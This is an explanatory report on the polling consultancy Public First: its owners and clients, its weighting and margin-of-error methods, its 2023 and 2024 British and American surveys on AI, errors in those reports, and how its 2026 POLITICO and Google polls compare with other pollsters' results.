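# Public First's surveys of British and American attitudes to AI, and its reports on AI's economic value

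## What Public First is, who pays for its AI work and how it polls

Public First is a policy research and polling consultancy with a head office in London and another office in Washington, DC. Rachel Wolf and James Frayne, a married couple, founded it in 2016. It surveyed British and American adults about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023 and 2024, and has since polled on AI for clients including Google and the news organisation POLITICO. It also writes reports for Google that estimate the monetary value of AI and of Google's own products. All of this work appears under one name, but public surveys and economic models commissioned by a company are different kinds of evidence.

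Public First sells policy advice, economic modelling and opinion research, according to its *How We Help Clients*. It also offers international clients communications work, including "narrative development" and help with the media. Some jobs combine several services. For Sizewell C, a British nuclear power project, the firm says it modelled the economic case, recruited more than 250 businesses as backers and built political support for government approval. Public First can also release polls and economic reports together. On 16 September 2026 it published polling for the payments company Visa and a report crediting digital payments with £88 billion of additional sales for British businesses between 2019 and 2025.

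Both founders have backgrounds in Conservative politics. Wolf, the chief executive, advised Boris Johnson on his first campaign for mayor of London, worked in 10 Downing Street as the prime minister's adviser on education and innovation, and co-wrote the Conservative Party's 2019 election manifesto, according to Public First's *People*. Frayne ran the campaign that defeated plans for a regional assembly in the North East of England and was director of communications at the Department for Education in 2011 and 2012, according to Public First's *Team*, an older staff list. DeSmog, a website that investigates climate-change denial and fossil-fuel lobbying, reports in its critical profile *Public First* that he had also been campaign director of the TaxPayers' Alliance, a group that campaigns for lower taxes.

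The staff are more politically mixed than the founders. Andy Harrop, a director, led the Labour-affiliated Fabian Society from 2011 to 2024, and the older staff list includes a former adviser to the Labour leader Keir Starmer. The firm's commercial ties probably matter more to its AI work than its party ties. Amy Price, who spoke for the firm when the 2024 British survey came out, was its director for technology policy. Her entry in the staff list says she had worked with Google, Meta and Uber, among others, "to develop compelling policy positions". Readers should know that the firm has a standing interest in the technology industry's goodwill, though a pollster can still write fair questions about an industry it advises.

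### Ownership and clients

Public First has belonged to Stonehaven Global Holdings (SHGH) since 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), which advised the sellers, announced the deal on 27 March 2025, and Public First announced it in May. *Public First joins Stonehaven Group to bolster international economics and policy expansion* (Bater, 2025) describes a group of about 150 consultants that earned more than half its revenue outside Britain. The group then consisted of Public First, the sustainability consultancy Robertsbridge, and Stonehaven, which does policy, advocacy and communications work. Wolf stayed on as chief executive and joined the SHGH board, while Frayne became an adviser. The American political groups Public First and Public First Action are separate organisations and do not belong to SHGH.

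Wolf said in the announcement of the sale that, with Stonehaven, the firm could "help our clients campaign to change policy", and that clients increasingly demanded this. Public First is now part of a group whose business includes advocacy. This doesn't make any given poll wrong, but it gives readers reason to ask who commissioned it and what they hoped to do with the result.

The British lobbying register gives only a small part of the answer. The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Guidance on registration and quarterly information returns* (2025) sets out the rules under a 2014 Act. Anyone who lobbies on behalf of paying clients must register beforehand and then report each quarter the clients for whom they lobbied or took payment to lobby. A company would have no reason to appear on the register if it bought only a poll or an economic model from Public First, or if its own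 employees did its lobbying. Transparency International UK's *Post legislative review of Part 1 of the Lobbying Act 2014* (2025) attributes the lack of meaningful transparency about lobbying in Britain to this narrow scope, together with poor data on ministers' meetings.

The available information about the firm's entries is also old. DeSmog, relying on an October 2019 article in *The Independent*, names two clients from the register: the shale gas company Cuadrilla Resources and the Internet Association, a trade body whose members included Google, Amazon and Uber. The Internet Association's entry shows that the firm's work for large technology companies began before its AI surveys. The firm's own publicity is a better guide to its more recent clients. It displays the logos of Google, Microsoft and Meta, and names TikTok and the delivery company DoorDash as having commissioned economic reports.

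### Who paid for the AI surveys

The first pair of surveys has no declared sponsor. *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Murphy, 2023), published on 30 March 2023, reports samples of 2,003 adults in Britain and 2,053 in the United States, though the front page of the American polling tables (the results for every question, broken down by age, sex and other groups) gives 2,052. Neither document names a client. Public First may have paid for the surveys itself, as consultancies often do to advertise their expertise.

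In 2024 the firm's partner was the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank on data and technology policy. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan. In *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*, Bhatti says Public First conducted the British survey "in partnership with" the Center, but does not say whether the Center paid for all of it, shared the cost, or only helped to write the questions and publicise the answers.

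The Center's views are easier to establish than its payments. Its stated purpose is to promote policies that maximise the benefits of innovation with data. In *What Does The U.S. Public Think About AI?*, the Center's introduction to the American report, Castro argues that policymakers have to build public support for AI and complains that the media regularly vilify the companies that make it. A partner with those views might prefer some questions to others and lead its press release with the optimistic answers. The Center also publicised results that suited it less, however. The headline on the British release begins with optimism but goes on to worries about jobs and misinformation, and the text reports that two-thirds of British adults thought AI likely to increase unemployment.

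| Year | Country | Sponsor or partner named | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United Kingdom | None | 2,003 |
| 2023 | United States | None | 2,053 (2,052 in the tables) |
| 2024 | United Kingdom | Center for Data Innovation, as partner; payer not stated | Over 2,000 |
| 2024 | United States | Center for Data Innovation, as publisher; payer not stated | Not given in Castro's introduction |

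The firm has kept polling about AI since then. For example, *Latest Polling* lists a February 2026 survey on AI and dating. The titles of client polls often include the sponsor's name, so it is easier to tell who paid for them than for the 2023 surveys.

### How the firm makes a poll

Public First's typical method note is two sentences long. The note in *New polling for the Centre for Democracy and Technology (UK)* (Abdul-Karim, 2026) describes an anonymous online survey of 2,000 British adults about encryption, carried out from 20 to 27 April and weighted by education, region, and gender combined with age. Public First published the results on 27 August, four months after the fieldwork. The gap was longer for the Visa survey, whose British respondents answered in autumn 2025 for a release in September 2026. Because AI changes quickly, the fieldwork date matters more than the release date.

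Respondents to such surveys normally come from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. Pollsters tend to buy access to a panel from a specialist supplier and set quotas so that the sample roughly resembles the country. The front page of the 2023 American tables does not name a supplier, so an outsider cannot check how the panel recruited its members.

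Public First's published list of tables for the 2023 American survey has well over a hundred entries. The survey starts with ten questions on the respondent's personality and several on politics before it turns to technology. It also asked how familiar respondents were with "Panagosha", apparently a made-up word of the kind pollsters use to see how many people claim knowledge they cannot have. One question asked American adults whether government should spend more on "public services like the NHS", evidently a leftover from the British version. The slip does not affect the questions about AI, but it shows that the two questionnaires were closely related.

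Public First asked some questions of only part of the sample. For instance, it asked people who opposed using AI to check shoppers' ages why they opposed it, and the percentages for that follow-up are shares of those opponents, not of all adults. Anyone quoting a figure from the tables needs to check its base, the pollsters' term for the group the percentage is taken from.

After a survey, Public First weights the responses by raking, also called iterative proportional fitting. Each respondent starts with a weight of 1. The firm scales the weights until the sample matches the population on one trait, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment makes the earlier matches slightly less exact, so the firm repeats the process until every trait fits. In the 2023 American survey the traits were race, education, state, and age interlocked with gender, which means the firm matched groups such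 as women aged 18 to 24 directly rather than matching age and gender separately.

In an invented example, a pollster surveys 100 people from a population that is half women and half men, and in which 35% have a degree. The sample has too many women (60) and far too many graduates (55).

| Invented group | Respondents | After matching sex | After matching education | Settled total | Final weight per person |
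|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 40 | 33.3 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 0.60 |
| Women without | 20 | 16.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 1.30 |
| Men with a degree | 15 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 0.73 |
| Men without | 25 | 31.3 | 42.4 | 39.1 | 1.56 |

The pollster first multiplies every woman's weight by 50/60 and every man's by 50/40. This balances the sexes, but graduates still make up 52 of the 100. The second step scales graduates down to 35 and everyone else up to 65, which lowers the number of women to 45. A few more rounds bring both traits to their targets. If 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others had used a chatbot, chatbot use would be 51% in the raw sample and 47% in the weighted one.

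Raking can correct only for the traits the pollster weights by. If too few non-graduates answer, it gives more weight to those who did, which assumes they resemble those who did not. This is a weakness in a survey about AI, because everyone on an online panel is online and comfortable filling in forms on a screen. If panel members without degrees are more interested in technology than other people without degrees, the weighted result will still overstate the country's familiarity with AI, and weighting by age, education and region would not reveal the error.

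The same weakness affects the margin of error that readers often attach to a poll of this size. For a percentage p and a sample of n people, the usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 50% and n at 2,000, it gives about 2.2 percentage points. If the survey were repeated many times, 19 results in 20 would fall within that distance of the truth. The formula assumes a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and everyone selected replies. This is one type of probability sample, in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. A pollster can come close to it by drawing addresses at random from a postal list and pursuing the people who live there, which is slow and expensive. Nobody knows how likely a given adult was to join an online panel, and many adults had no chance of joining.

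Strictly, then, the 2-point margin does not apply to a Public First poll. It is still useful as a rough measure of the error from asking 2,000 people instead of everybody, but it leaves out any error from the make-up of the panel. Even the sampling error is usually somewhat larger than the formula implies, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. A common approximation for that size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the invented example, 100 respondents have an effective sample size of about 85. The same proportional loss in a poll of 2,000 would raise the margin from 2.2 points to about 2.4.

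The margin of error is larger when fewer people answer a question, and is nearly 6 points for 300 people. Comparisons between years are also less certain than either year's result, with a margin of about 3 points on the difference between two surveys of 2,000 people. In 2023, 49% of British adults expected human-level AI by the 2030s, and in 2024, 47% did. Bhatti was right to treat these results as level, because the difference is within that margin.

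Public First cites its membership of the British Polling Council (BPC) on the front page of its tables, including the American ones. The BPC is the British pollsters' association, and it requires members to publish the methods and questions behind any poll they make public. This rule lets anyone read the full wording, find the stray NHS question and see which respondents each percentage leaves out. Membership doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A poll can meet the disclosure rules and still use an unrepresentative panel or questions that lean towards the client's view, and readers have to spot these problems in the tables themselves.

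## The 2023 and 2024 surveys of British and American adults

Public First published its findings in four reports, one for each country in each year, all titled *What does the public think about AI?* Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) wrote the first British report, and Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) wrote the first American one. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) followed up the American survey in May 2024. The second British report has two versions, a June PDF by Dupont, Baron and colleagues (2024) and a July web page by Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024). AI has become far more capable since then, so the reports are now mainly a record of what people thought when chatbots were new.

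The 2023 surveys polled about 2,000 adults in each country, starting on 8 March. The British survey ended on 14 March and the American one on 19 March. OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, on 14 March, so probably some Americans but almost no British respondents answered after its release.

The 2024 design is harder to reconstruct because Dupont and colleagues drew on four polls across the two countries but did not give their dates or sizes in the reports. Murphy (2024), in *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US*, describes two of them, one of 1,010 British adults from 2 to 8 May and one of 1,007 Americans from 1 to 3 May. ITIF's press release, *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024), mentions over 2,000 American adults. Public First most likely ran two polls in each country, each of about 1,000 people. It may have asked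 some questions in only one of a country's two polls, which would make those results less precise.

### What changed between the two years

The firm asked several questions in both years, or at least questions on the same subject.

| Answer | Base | UK, 2023 to 2024 | US, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase unemployment | All adults | 64% to 66% | 53% to 59% |
| Human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, or already here | All adults | 49% to 47% | 56% to 55% |
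| Support using AI to diagnose patients | All adults | 45% to 38% | 47% to 37% |
| Support it if a human doctor double-checks | All adults | 76% to 73% | 68% to 70% |
| AI is developing faster than expected | All adults | 38% to 54% | 42% to 51% |
| My job would disappear if AI could do it | Workers in 2023; not stated for 2024 | 30% to 24% | 29% to 28% |

The margin of error on a change between two polls is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two results and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. For results near 50% in two samples of 2,000, the margin is about 3 points. If only one 2024 poll of about 1,000 people included a question, the margin is 3.8 points, and unequal weights could raise it slightly above 4.

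Assuming the worse case for 2024, the American figure on unemployment rose 6 points, from 53% of 2,052 people to 59% of 1,007, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The true rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The falls in support for AI diagnosis also exceed their margins of error in both countries, as do the increases in the share who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. The changes in the British result on unemployment and in both results on human-level AI do not, so there is no good reason to read a trend into them.

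The six-point rise passes the test for sampling error, but a change in the question could still explain it. In 2023 Public First asked Americans what impact AI would have on unemployment and offered five answers, from a significant increase to a significant decrease. The 2024 figure is the share who thought it "likely" that AI would increase unemployment, which may come from a differently worded question. Some people who would have chosen "neither increase or decrease" in 2023 could have agreed in 2024 that an increase was likely. The rise is therefore suggestive, but it is weaker evidence of growing worry than its size implies.

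The results on diagnosis have a similar problem. In 2023 respondents had to imagine an AI that could diagnose people from the symptoms they described, while the 2024 reports describe the question only as one about using AI to diagnose patients. A real shift is still likely, because the change was large. British opposition rose from 24% to 35% and support fell, cutting supporters' lead from 21 points to 3. But support for AI diagnosis double-checked by a doctor barely moved in either country. People seem to have become warier of AI diagnosis in general without turning against the version a health service would be most likely to introduce.

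Feelings about AI changed less than the reports suggest. Curiosity was the most common emotion in both years and both countries. Dupont and colleagues report that people were about a fifth more likely to choose negative emotions in 2024, but this is a relative increase. For example, 17% of British adults said they felt scared in 2023, and a rise of a fifth on that figure would be about 3 percentage points.

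Use of ChatGPT grew much faster. The share who had used it more than once rose from 19% to 43% in Britain and from 20% to 35% in the United States. But these may not be shares of all adults. In the 2023 American questionnaire, Public First asked people which AI tools they had heard of, and then whether they had used each one. If it asked the second question only of people who had heard of the tool, 43% is a share of those who had heard of ChatGPT, a group that roughly doubled in a year.

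In 2023, 45% of American workers thought an AI could do their job better than them within a decade. Workers made up half the sample, so those who thought this were about 22% of all adults. The 2024 surveys replaced this question with a score out of 10 for the chance that AI could do the job as well within 20 years. The averages were 4.3 in Britain and 4.7 in the United States, which are not comparable with the 2023 percentages.

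### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Dupont and colleagues describe their question on timing as being about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a human across all kinds of thinking, but they asked respondents more simply when an AI would first be "as smart as a human". In 2023, 28% of Americans thought this had already happened, 14% chose 2023 to 2029 and 14% chose the 2030s, making a total of 56% by the end of the 2030s. In both 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of British respondents thought it had already happened. It would be a mistake to read these totals as forecasts of AGI, because a large part of each is a judgement about the chatbots of the day.

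Answers to a follow-up question help to explain this. Public First asked which abilities an AI would need to match human intelligence. In 2023, 47% of Americans chose holding a conversation, which ChatGPT could already do, while only 40% chose discovering a new scientific idea. And 45% said it would have to feel emotions, which most AI researchers would leave out of a definition of AGI.

In 2024 the firm added questions on superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Among British adults, 51% said trying to create one was a bad idea, 21% said it was a good idea, and 60% said it was dangerous. Among Americans, 23% said it was a good idea. Some respondents may have formed their opinions while filling in the survey, and those opinions could change easily once they hear more, since 40% of British adults and 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI companies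 were trying to build such a system.

Respondents were mostly pessimistic about what a superintelligence would do. In Britain, 70% thought people would use it to create new weapons and 38% thought it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation, while 27% expected economic growth to accelerate radically. Americans gave similar answers on destruction (40%) and growth (30%), and 47% thought a superintelligence was likely to seek power for itself.

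In 2024, 24% of British adults and 22% of Americans put the chance that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity within 100 years above 10%. The 2023 surveys asked about "an advanced AI" instead, so the two years' results do not show a trend. The 2024 reports also compare AI with other dangers. The British figure for AI was 10 points higher than the one for an asteroid, so about 14% of British adults gave an asteroid more than a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity this century. Astronomers put that risk many thousands of times lower. People probably use such scales to express how worried they are, so their answers are poor evidence of what probability they would defend.

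### Regulation, and how the wording moved the answers

In 2023, 62% of British adults supported a new government agency to regulate AI models, like the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and 50% of American adults supported an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. Respondents rated the idea from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), and Dupont and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as support. On the same scale, 23% of Americans opposed it, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

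The 2024 surveys listed more policies and let people say whether each one should happen now, was unnecessary now but might be needed later, or was a bad idea. The same ten policies had majority support for immediate action in both countries.

| Policy that should happen now (2024) | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly mark AI-generated content | 76% | 66% |
| Make AI companies legally liable for harm | 70% | 64% |
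| Make companies disclose training data and safety tests | 68% | 60% |
| Create an intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety | 68% | 59% |
| Ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments | 65% | 64% |
| Track data centres and advanced chips | 63% | 53% |
| Hold regular global conferences on AI | 61% | 54% |
| Ban AI-generated content in political campaigns | 57% | 57% |
| Strengthen the safety net for affected workers | 57% | 56% |
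| Offer government-sponsored retraining | 56% | 52% |

A ban on new AI research was unpopular. Among British adults, 17% wanted one immediately and 40% called it a bad idea, compared with 22% and 35% of Americans. In 2023, on the seven-point scale, 48% of Americans had rated a ban as a bad idea. The 13-point fall is weak evidence that opposition declined, because mild opponents could now choose a new option, "maybe later".

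Most people also agreed that governments needed to move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences (56% in Britain and 60% in the United States). Since 76% of British adults wanted labelling now and 56% wanted caution, at least 32% must have wanted both. The two views can be consistent, because a person can want one specific rule and still distrust hasty legislation. But survey respondents also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they see no downside, and neither question mentioned one.

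Public First tried to deal with this by asking people to choose between two opposed statements. The first was that their country should stay at the technological frontier and develop AI rapidly, so that it has the world's most powerful systems. The second was that it should develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead". Among British adults, 39% chose the frontier, 43% chose responsible development and 18% did not know. Americans leaned the other way, with 43% choosing the frontier and 35% responsible development.

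The British result is close to a tie. The gap was 4 points, and the margin of error on a gap between two answers to the same question is about 4 points with 2,000 respondents and 5 to 6 points with 1,000. The American gap of 8 points is larger than either margin.

The two options are also unevenly worded. Responsible development is paired with a drawback, a lead for China, while rapid development is paired with a benefit and no mention of accidents or misuse. Neither option suits someone who thinks a country can be careful and still lead. The question is a fair measure of how people react to the argument about China, which matters in politics, but it doesn't show that only 35% of Americans want companies to develop AI responsibly.

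In another question from the British survey, Public First asked about the pace of advanced AI without mentioning China. Only 10% of adults wanted to accelerate it, while 35% wanted to keep the current pace and 40% wanted to slow down. The share choosing rapid development was almost four times as large when the question framed the alternative as falling behind.

The 2023 American tables contain a similar contrast on regulation. One question asked who should decide what people may do with AI, and respondents could tick as many answers as they liked. Only 19% ticked "an independent regulator", compared with 34% for the courts, 32% for national governments and 26% for the companies that make AI. Yet half of the same sample liked the idea of an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Some of the gap comes from the format, because people rarely tick everything they agree with, as Dupont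 and colleagues point out in a note to the British report. Mentioning a familiar agency may also have raised support in the other question.

### Errors in the reports

The most serious error concerns the risk of extinction from advanced AI. In the 2023 tables, 12% of Americans put this risk at 1 in 10, 7% at 1 in 2, and 7% above 1 in 2, so 26% of all adults gave it at least a 10% chance. Another 28% did not know. Among the 72% who gave an answer, the share is 36% (26/72).

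Dupont and colleagues print different figures. Their summary gives 19% and calls it "just over a quarter", while the main text gives 26% of those who expressed an opinion. Leaving out the 7% who thought extinction more likely than not produces both figures. The remaining groups, 12% and another 7%, add up to 19% of all respondents, which is 26% of the 72% who expressed an opinion. The American report thus omits the most pessimistic respondents and understates the result by 10 percentage points among people with an opinion.

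The British report's summary gives the figure as 21% of all adults, and its main text gives it as 27% of those with an opinion. The two figures are compatible, but a reader who quotes 27% as a share of the British public overstates it. If the British calculation has the same omission, both figures are too low.

A few claims about majorities are also wrong. Dupont and colleagues write that a new regulator had majority support in every American demographic they tested, but the tables show support at 45% among Republicans, 47% among independents and 46% among women. It would have been accurate to say that more people in each of these groups supported the regulator than opposed it. Both 2023 summaries also state that a majority wanted to ban AI tools for homework as well as exams, but only 41% in Britain and 36% in the United States wanted a ban for homework.

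The summary of the American report mistakenly gives the British figures on education. It reports that 63% supported a ban on AI in exams, 41% supported a ban in homework and 61% thought it impossible to stop children using AI for homework, while the main text gives 55%, 36% and 55%. The main text also appears to contain British figures. It places the typical American forecast for human-level AI in the 2030s and gives 21% as the share who thought it already existed, both of which match the British report. The summary gives 2023 to 2029 and 28%. The tables confirm the 28%, and they support the earlier date if people who did not know are excluded.

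The method note for the American survey seems to be a British one. According to the note, Public First weighted the results by social grade, a British classification based on occupation, but the tables, which are almost certainly right, list race, education and state.

The two versions of the 2024 British report by Dupont and colleagues, a PDF and a web page, differ in smaller ways. In the main text, regular chatbot use is 15% in the PDF and 13% on the web page, and optimism about technology is 56% in the PDF and 53% on the web page. The web page's British quotations also include one from a 45-year-old man who thinks the United States must lead in AI. The American report attributes the same sentence to a Republican aged 35 to 44.

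The misplaced quotation does not affect the statistics, and a gap of 2 or 3 points hardly changes the findings on chatbot use or optimism. Such a gap could still mislead someone comparing the figures with another year, because 3 points is about the smallest change the surveys can detect. The errors on extinction, majorities and education matter more, since a journalist or official is likely to take a figure from the summary without checking the tables.

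### How others have used the surveys

The Center for Data Innovation's headlines for the two 2024 surveys suggest a national contrast that the reports do not establish. The US release described Americans as divided on whether AI would make things better or worse, while the British one described people there as more optimistic than not. Dupont and colleagues use nearly the same words for both countries, saying that people were "moderately more likely" to have positive than negative expectations. In the United States, the gap never exceeded 10 points on any subject tested.

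*What does the public think about AI*, a review of public opinion studies by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The forced choice about China is a good example of framing. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, has warned that Public First may have an agenda.

The firm's ties to technology companies make bias a reasonable concern, but the errors in these reports do not consistently favour the industry. The reports leave out the most pessimistic answers, which makes the public look less afraid of AI. They also wrongly claim majority support for a regulator in every group, and for a ban on AI in homework, which makes the public look keener on restrictions than it was. The errors look more like the result of hasty copying and editing than an attempt to favour one side.

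## Polls for POLITICO, Google and other clients in 2026, compared with other pollsters' results

Public First repeated its survey series in the United States in 2025, again with the Center for Data Innovation. It presented the results in Washington on 13 May at ITIF's public discussion *How Americans Feel About AI* (2025). The series' website still showed the 2024 British edition in February 2026, and there is no sign of a newer British edition or a 2026 American one.

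In their 2025 slides, Dupont and colleagues report that more Americans expected AI to make things better than to make them worse, though a majority thought it likely to increase unemployment. Enthusiasm for adopting specific AI policies immediately had fallen, and more people called them bad ideas. Just over 21% expected AGI before the end of the decade, which could be a rise or a fall since 2023, depending on whether that figure includes people who think human-level AI already exists.

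Most of the firm's newer evidence on AI comes from polls for clients. These polls use different questions from the series, so they cannot extend its trends, but other pollsters asked Americans and Britons similar questions in the same year.

### The POLITICO Poll

For the POLITICO Poll, a joint project, Public First runs surveys on a range of policy subjects and POLITICO's journalists write up the results each month. From 16 to 19 January 2026, the firm surveyed 2,093 American adults online about data centres, which house the servers that run AI and other internet services. Plautz and Marshall (2026) reported in *What do people know about data centers?* that 37% would support a new data centre within three miles of their home, 28% would oppose it and 36% took neither side.

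Many of these opinions were not firmly held. About a quarter of respondents did not know what a data centre was or picked a wrong description, such as a place where the public can play virtual-reality games. Among people open to having a data centre nearby, a $10 rise in the monthly energy bill halved support, and at $25, 39% still backed the project.

The poll's comparison of two question wordings is its most useful part for judging other surveys. Half of adults supported building more data centres across the country. Public First also asked about a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centres. With this wording, support fell from 49% to 28% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, from 36% to 15% among voters undecided about the midterm elections, and from 41% to 26% among women. The new wording added both Trump's name and AI, so the results do not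 show how much of the fall each one caused. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar quoted by Plautz and Marshall, thought Trump's name mattered most to Democrats and undecided voters because their answers changed the most.

Public First polled 2,035 American adults about AI from 11 to 14 April, according to Guavy's *Public Skepticism of AI and Crypto May Pose Challenge for Tech-Backed Candidates*, a summary from an AI-run news service. Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) published the results on 3 May in POLITICO's *Poll*, an article about political spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. They report that 44% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 49% of Harris voters and 46% of Trump voters. Nearly half of all respondents thought AI was likely to eliminate more jobs than it created, and 43% thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

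Two-thirds of respondents wanted lawmakers either to regulate the industry strictly or to set broad principles for it. Combining the two answers makes the public look more united than it was, since a company that would fight strict regulation might accept broad principles. Respondents were also much less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules than one backed by a group seeking stricter rules. Real voters rarely know about such backing, and only 9% of respondents had heard of Leading the Future, a pro-AI group that had raised more than $75 million.

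POLITICO reported in a separate article on divisions among Republicans that 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles. Trump voters split evenly, 42% to 42%, on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and 16% did not know.

The same article describes a new version of the forced choice about China from the 2024 surveys. Respondents chose whether AI should be made safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster, or developed as quickly as possible to beat China, "even if it means fewer safeguards". Trump voters who identified with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. Unlike the 2024 question, the new one states a drawback for each option, which makes it fairer. Comparing the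 results with those from 2024 does not measure a change of opinion, because the wording and the groups both differ.

Public First has also continued to poll for POLITICO in Britain. *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026) reports a February survey of 2,042 adults, and a later notice by Walkden reports an August sample of 2,007. Neither notice states the poll's subject, so there is no reason to count either poll as an AI poll.

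### Why POLITICO's figure is lower than other pollsters'

Other pollsters found far more Americans who thought AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the share at 64%, 20 points above POLITICO's. The margin of error on that difference is less than 4 points, so chance does not explain the gap.

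Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) provide two more results for testing the other explanations. AP-NORC's middle figure in the table comes from the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly | Not sure or no answer |
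|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| POLITICO | 11–14 April | 44% | – | – | – |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The polls' dates explain little of the difference between their results. Pew had already found 63% in February, so the gap between POLITICO's result in April and AP-NORC's in September does not by itself show that alarm surged between those months. Another YouGov poll put the figure at 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Opinion did sour over a longer period. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. But for timing to explain the results, alarm would have had to fall 19 points between February and April and then rise more than 20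 by mid-May, which would be extraordinary.

"Don't know" answers could account for some of the gap. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three main answers, whereas a poll that makes it easy to say "not sure" will have lower figures for everything else. If 16% of POLITICO's respondents had no opinion, as among Trump voters on risks and benefits, the 44% would be 52% of those with an opinion (44/84). The equivalent figure for Pew is 75% (63/84). POLITICO's result would match Pew's only if about 41% of its respondents had given no opinion, and AP-NORC's only if about 32% had. Those rates are possible if the question made it easy to answer "don't know", but they are at least twice the rate among Trump voters on the other question.

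The type of sample alone does not explain the difference either, because YouGov also uses an online panel and its results are close to those of the probability panels. Public First's respondents could still be more favourable to technology than YouGov's. POLITICO's figures for Trump and Harris voters are each 20 to 22 points below YouGov's for Republicans and Democrats, respectively, which would fit a difference in the sample or the question that affected everyone about equally.

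AP-NORC's September figure differed more by party, at 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump had by then publicly opposed a slowdown that some leaders of AI companies were calling for. This may have drawn some Republicans back towards his position.

The second comparison is on data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a probability-panel survey. About 1,300 adults took part in each wave, and 1,241 took part in both. They were asked whether they would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area".

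| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plautz and Marshall, for POLITICO | 16–19 January | 37% | 28% | 36% |
| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 14% | 61% | 25% |

Both pollsters offered a neutral answer, so the answer options cannot explain much of the gap. POLITICO's question also put the data centre within three miles of the respondent's home, which should have made it less welcome than one "in your area". Opposition was growing, and the Annenberg researchers found the same increase among people who had answered twice. But that increase was 12 points in about four months, while opposition in POLITICO's poll was 21 points lower only a month or two before the first Annenberg wave. POLITICO also asked about having roads, railway stations, shopping malls and warehouses nearby, which may have softened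 the answers by making a data centre seem more ordinary.

The results differ in the same direction on jobs. Nearly half of POLITICO's respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while another YouGov poll (2026) found in February that most Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Each of these gaps could have its own cause, but together they suggest that the POLITICO Poll's sample is somewhat more comfortable with AI than the country is. A news organisation has no obvious reason to want that result, so how the firm recruits respondents is a likelier cause than the sponsor's wishes.

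Other polls give more support to the results on regulation. In Annenberg's two waves, 7% and then 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI, which fits POLITICO's finding that few Trump voters wanted government to stay out. Among all adults, 65% and then 68% thought it had done too little. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% supported independent safety standards.

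Both pollsters also asked who should take charge of regulation. POLITICO found that 59% of Trump voters preferred the federal government and 24% the states. In Annenberg's first wave, 47% of Republicans preferred the federal government and 15% the states. The figures look far apart because 37% of Annenberg's Republicans were not sure. Among those who gave a preference, 71% of Trump voters and 76% of Republicans chose the federal government. The gap was wider between Harris voters (65%) and Democrats (79%).

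The share of Americans concerned about the pace of AI is better estimated at 60% to 70% than at POLITICO's 44%. The POLITICO Poll is more useful for comparing groups within one survey, such as MAGA and other Trump voters, because a sample's lean towards technology often affects both groups similarly.

### Google's British polling and two independent yardsticks

Google commissioned two British surveys from Public First in spring 2026. According to Walkden's *New Polling for Google UK* (2026), the firm surveyed 5,583 adults online from 20 March to 2 April and another 2,019 from 20 to 26 March. It asked about their attitudes to AI and how they used AI and Google's services. It published the results on 30 June in separate sets of tables for AI and Google. Walkden's notice gives no findings. The monetary estimates in Google's economic reports also draw on polling of this kind.

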